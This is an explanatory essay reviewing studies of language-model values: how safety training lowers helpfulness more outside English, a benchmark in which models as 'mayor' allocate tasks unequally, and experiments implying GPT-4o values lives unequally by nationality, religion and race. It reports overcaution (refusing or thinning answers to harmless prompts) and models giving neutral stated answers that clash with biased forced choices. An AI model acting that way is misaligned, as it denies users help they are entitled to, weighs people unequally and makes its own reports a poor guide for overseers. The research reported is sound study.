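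To separate the effect of safety training from a model's weaker command of some languages, researchers compared each model with a copy whose refusal mechanism they had disabled. They used prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, which a good model should answer fully. Another AI model judged which of the two answers was more helpful. The "safety cost" in a language is the share of comparisons in which the copy's answer was judged more helpful.

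The test covered Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, with 100 prompts from each of three collections in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In most cases, safety training reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English. For users of many of these languages, it also did less to prevent harmful answers. Even in Chinese, where the gain in safety was nearly the same as in English, helpfulness usually fell more.

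Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 were exceptions. Llama 3.3 had a smaller gap, and Qwen3 had low costs in some languages. But Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's low costs to safeguards that often failed outside English, so they are of little benefit to users who need those safeguards.

Counting only refusals would have missed much of the problem. Refusals accounted for most of the loss in helpfulness in the collection of prompts closest to the line between safe and unsafe. In the other two collections, the difference in refusals between languages was close to zero in most cases, but the difference in helpfulness remained. The models with safeguards often gave less practical or less complete answers. A company that checked only whether its model refused equally often in Thai and English could wrongly conclude that it treated speakers of both languages alike.

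The comparison has limits. An AI translator produced the prompts in other languages, the AI judge may be biased, and disabling refusals isn't quite the same as never training the model for safety. Yoon and colleagues checked for some of these problems, including whether disabling refusals hurt ordinary performance more in some languages than in others. The results come from four open models, and newer systems may do better.

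The study doesn't show why the gap exists. One plausible reason is that developers do most of their safety training in English. If so, mistakes in Thai get little weight in the pooled data because few of the training examples are in Thai. Collecting the same number of examples in each language might not be enough, since they could improve the model less in some languages than in others. Limiting the harm to each language group would address the outcome directly, but the developer would first have to measure helpfulness in every language, because counting refusals doesn't measure how much less helpful a cautious answer is.

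## Language models that divide work and trade off lives

Preference training can shape how a language model weighs one person against another. In one set of experiments, models divided work among recipients known only by letter codes, and a few recipients got most of it. In another, GPT-4o chose between saving people from different countries, and its choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

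"Utility" means different things in the two sets of experiments. In the work experiments, it means a recipient's welfare, which the researchers measured by counting tasks. In the experiments on lives, it is a number for how strongly the model favours an outcome. That number doesn't measure anyone's welfare, but it can be used to estimate how much weight the model's choices give to different people.

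### Twelve workers and a mayor

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) told each of 20 language models that it was the mayor of a small town and had to assign tasks to the town's 12 members. The members were smaller language models of very different ability, identified by codes such as AAA. A member earned a commission for every task it received, even if it got the answer wrong. The researchers counted the tasks each member received as its welfare.

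The researchers used 63 sequences of 50 tasks, which were mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts. They grouped the tasks so that the same members did well throughout a sequence. If a member failed, the mayor could give the task to someone else, so a sequence took about 100 rounds.

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which adds up the gaps between every pair of members:

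Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m)

Here xᵢ is the number of tasks member i received, n is the number of members and m is the average number of tasks per member. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. If k of the 12 members share all the work equally and the rest get none, fairness is k/12, so a fairness of 0.5 is as unequal as six members splitting all the work equally while the other six do none.

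Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of computing them. The combined score is fairness multiplied by efficiency.

Shi and colleagues compared the models with some simple rules. The fairness rule gives each task to the member who has had the fewest tasks, and the efficiency rule chooses among the members with the best returns so far. The table includes four of the 20 models.

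| Who assigns the tasks | Fairness | As unequal as this many members sharing all the work | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 7.1 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 5.4 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 7.4 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 5.0 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 9.8 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
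| Fairness rule | 0.959 | 11.5 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency rule | 0.250 | 3.0 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

The fairness rule and the efficiency rule both had higher combined scores than any model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but the efficiency figures don't fit this well. An allocator designed only to maximize output should have done much better than these models did. GPT-5-High divided the work very unequally and was only slightly more efficient than the fairness rule. Hunyuan-TurboS was the most efficient model, and it achieved little more than half the efficiency of the efficiency rule. Grok 4 was less fair and less efficient than the fairness rule.

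Part of the explanation is that some models relied too much on the members' credentials. At the start, each mayor saw the members' scores on standard tests. The number of tasks that Grok 4 gave a member had a correlation of 0.88 with its test scores but only 0.26 with its actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. (All 20 models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

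### Unequal shares without a favourite

A mayor can produce unequal shares without favouring anyone. Suppose it always gives each task to the member with the highest expected return. This rule is anonymous, because if AAA and KKK swapped records, they would also swap shares. But only one member can have each task, so a member who is always only 1% better than the others gets all 50 tasks.

Early luck can make this worse. A sample of the feedback that mayors received marked one member's returns as "low" after it had failed its only task. If a mayor then avoids that member, it gets no more evidence about whether the failure was bad luck.

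This resembles Sen's example, in which maximising the sum favours whoever gets more out of the same income. But Jon's extra income made him better off. Here a commission is worth the same to every member, so dividing a given number of tasks differently doesn't change the members' total welfare. Concentrating the work benefits only the people who want the answers. A mayor who cared only about total commissions would have a reason to choose weak members, since each failure can create another paid attempt.

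Tasks are also a doubtful measure of welfare. The members were language models, and the prompt listed their scores on tests designed for language models, so a mayor could easily have thought it was choosing between pieces of software. Giving the best software most of the work isn't unfair to the rest. For human workers, a task requires effort as well as bringing pay, and 20 tasks may not be twice as good as 10.

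The combined score isn't neutral either. Shi and colleagues multiplied the two measures so that an allocator couldn't do well by sacrificing one of them completely, yet the efficiency rule took little account of fairness and still beat every model. Multiplying also builds in a particular tradeoff, in which doubling fairness makes up for halving efficiency. Taking the square root of fairness before multiplying would reverse the order of the two rules, with the efficiency rule scoring about 61 and the fairness rule about 38.

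Multiplying would be easier to justify if both measures described the same people's welfare. For example, average income times (1 − the Gini coefficient) for three people is a weighted sum of their incomes, with weights in the ratio 5:3:1 from poorest to richest. This is the same kind of rule as the 3, 2, 1 weights we applied to Kay, Ida and Jon. In the benchmark, however, fairness describes the members, while efficiency describes what the town gets from them.

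The researchers told the models to value equality, at least to some extent. They instructed them to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" and consider the fairness of the overall distribution, and showed them the Gini coefficient after each assignment. But they didn't tell the models how much equality mattered or that the two measures would be multiplied. "Fairly" can also mean giving work to those who do it best. The results therefore show how the models interpreted a vague instruction, which may differ from how they would divide work without one.

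### Shorter answers and social pressure

Shi and colleagues also limited how much the models could write before choosing a member. They report that models that "think less" become more utilitarian, but their detailed results only partly support this. When nine models had to explain each choice in one short sentence, eight divided the work more unequally, but only five became more efficient. Hunyuan-TurboS got worse on both measures, with fairness falling from 0.45 to 0.26 and efficiency from 69 to 47.

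Another test added a sentence or two of social pressure to the prompt for ten models. Threatening dismissal for unfairness raised average fairness by 0.08 and lowered efficiency by 6.3. Telling the mayor that fairness would strengthen its position had a similar effect. Appeals to justice and to the team's shared values raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03.

The researchers conclude that concrete consequences influence models more than moral arguments do. But the threat and the promise both began with an order to the mayor, "You must be fair", which the moral appeals did not include. That order alone might have had the same effect.

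### How to infer an exchange rate between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied whether models' choices fit a consistent set of values. They described two possible states of the world to a model and asked which it preferred, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". For example, one option might save some number of people in Japan from a terminal illness, and the other might save a different number in the United States. The researchers asked most questions ten times and presented the options in both orders.

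They then estimated exchange rates in three steps.

1. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² that fitted the model's choices as closely as possible. The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal average utilities give a probability of 50%.
2. For each country, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of saving different numbers of people N.
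3. They calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another.

Suppose a is 1 for both countries, while b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Saving one Japanese person then has a utility of 2.3. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, saving ten Americans has the same utility, so the exchange rate is ten Americans to one Japanese person.

The logarithm makes these exchange rates sensitive to small errors in utility. When *a* = 1, a utility gap of 0.7 gives an exchange rate of two to one, and a gap of 4.6 gives a hundred to one. The logarithm also means that the model isn't maximising a weighted sum of lives, because going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. If *a* differs between two countries, the exchange rate between them changes with the number of lives at stake.

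For GPT-4o, the method gave an exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life. American lives ranked well below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani lives. A similar experiment on religion gave a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life.

### What GPT-4o answers when it can be neutral

Mazeika and colleagues remark that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) came close to testing this in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 of the countries in Mazeika and colleagues' study, using a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle option every time. When they removed that option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as it had in that study.

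Khan and colleagues think that the forced choice largely created the hierarchy. Other models also often choose neutral answers when they can. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) included "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as options in questions about 24 models' stated preferences, the models chose one of the two between 48% and 100% of the time.

But indifference alone doesn't explain a consistent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which option was listed first. Averaging over both orders turns this into an even split, so a model indifferent between countries should rank them all equally. Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair in both directions and still found a hierarchy.

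GPT-4o may use nationality only to break ties. This could explain a choice between one American and one Japanese person, but not an exchange rate of ten to one, because someone who valued all lives equally would never save one person rather than nine. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have learned to give an impartial answer when one is available, while its other choices are partial. Khan and colleagues didn't estimate exchange rates, so their result can't show which explanation is right.

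People often describe this as a gap between stated and revealed preferences, terms that researchers define in different ways. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) calls a model's general principles its stated preferences and its choices in concrete scenarios its revealed preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) is stricter and counts a choice as revealing a preference only if the model faces the consequences. In its experiments, 20 models had to do the tasks they chose. No lives depended on GPT-4o's choices between countries, so by this standard those choices are also stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also describe their main method as asking for stated preferences. GPT-4o therefore gave conflicting answers to two kinds of question, and we can't tell from either set of answers what it would do if it controlled an ambulance service.

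### Changing the question

The size of the exchange rates depends heavily on wording. A reader who reran the experiment with the published code got about six American lives to one Japanese life. When the reader changed the options to state explicitly that whoever the model didn't save would die, the rate fell to 1.7 to one, and the rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

The original question was which state of the world is better, but a model could interpret it as which news is more welcome. As the reader pointed out, news that an American has recovered from malaria also implies that an American caught it, which is unusual and perhaps worrying. Someone could find this less welcome than similar news from Nigeria without valuing Americans less. The study's first author replied that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so the problem shouldn't arise. The author also reported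 that exchange rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering.

Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks, in which they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and put the questions in the middle of long programming tasks. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals. This doesn't contradict the reader's finding, because a correlation compares the pattern of the utilities and ignores their scale. If a new wording shrank every gap between countries to a third of its size, the correlation would still be perfect, but an exchange rate of ten to one would become about two to one. The ranking of countries is therefore better supported than the exchange rates.

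### Newer models

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The options included lives saved, grouped by country and by religion. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, so these models' answers were also consistent.

They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. For example, they asked a model to write an essay and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the essay won a competition. Other models judged the results without knowing what was at stake. The version written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The version written when the model was simply urged to do well won 76.8% of the time, so the test could detect extra effort.

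This is good evidence that the rankings don't motivate models the way a cause might motivate a person, but weaker evidence that the rankings are harmless. A doctor can work equally hard for every patient and still be biased about who gets the last bed. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations did follow their measured preferences, and such advice is much closer to deciding who gets help.

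Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, question how consistent the models' values are. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 passed this test for 41% of the combinations of outcome and alternative. With reasoning on, it passed for 59%, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed for 74%. The test is strict, since one small dip in preference across the seven versions counts as a failure, but the results cast doubt on any precise exchange rate.

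A blogger's replication with models from 2025 suggests that unequal values weren't limited to GPT-4o. In forced choices about saving people of different races, GPT-5 valued most groups almost equally but valued white people's lives about a twentieth as much as the others. Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across both race and sex. The replication used the same kind of question as the original study, so its ratios may be just as sensitive to wording.

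There is less evidence about how the leading models of 2026 value the lives of people in different countries. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it measures which countries they trust and whose growing influence they would welcome. A model could distrust a government and still value its citizens' lives as much as anyone else's. The tests also turn off the models' reasoning and discard refusals, so the results leave out some answers in which a model declines to take sides.

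### Swapping people and swapping facts

The two lines of experiment suggest different failures, and swapping people's positions can distinguish them. A mayor that assigns work purely by results passes this test because its values are symmetric. The inequality comes from applying those values to members who differ in ability. If GPT-4o would save one Japanese person rather than five Americans, but not one American rather than five Japanese people, its choices violate anonymity.

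A designer who dislikes the mayor's unequal shares can add inequality aversion or guarantee everyone a minimum amount of work, but neither remedy would make GPT-4o's values symmetric. Comparing people's outcomes isn't enough to detect asymmetric values, because unequal weights can produce equal outcomes, as they did for A and B.

A model with symmetric values could still fail a swap test, because nationality carries information about people's circumstances. The model might infer that people in Pakistan are poorer than people in the United States and give priority to the worse off. Exchanging people's circumstances along with their nationalities would then reverse its choice. This could explain why American lives ranked below Pakistani ones, but it is a less likely explanation for why atheists ranked above Christians, since it is hard to see why atheists would be needier.

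Some results look more like reactions to words than judgements about people. In the blogger's replication, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable of several groups and "illegal aliens" as nearly the least valuable. The two phrases describe the same people, so no set of welfare weights can explain the difference.

A better test would describe both groups in full, with the same ages, incomes and chances of recovery, and change only the nationality. If the model still favoured one group, we could not attribute this to its inferences about their needs. The test should also let the model reason before answering and give it a real allocation task, with options that include an equal split or a lottery.
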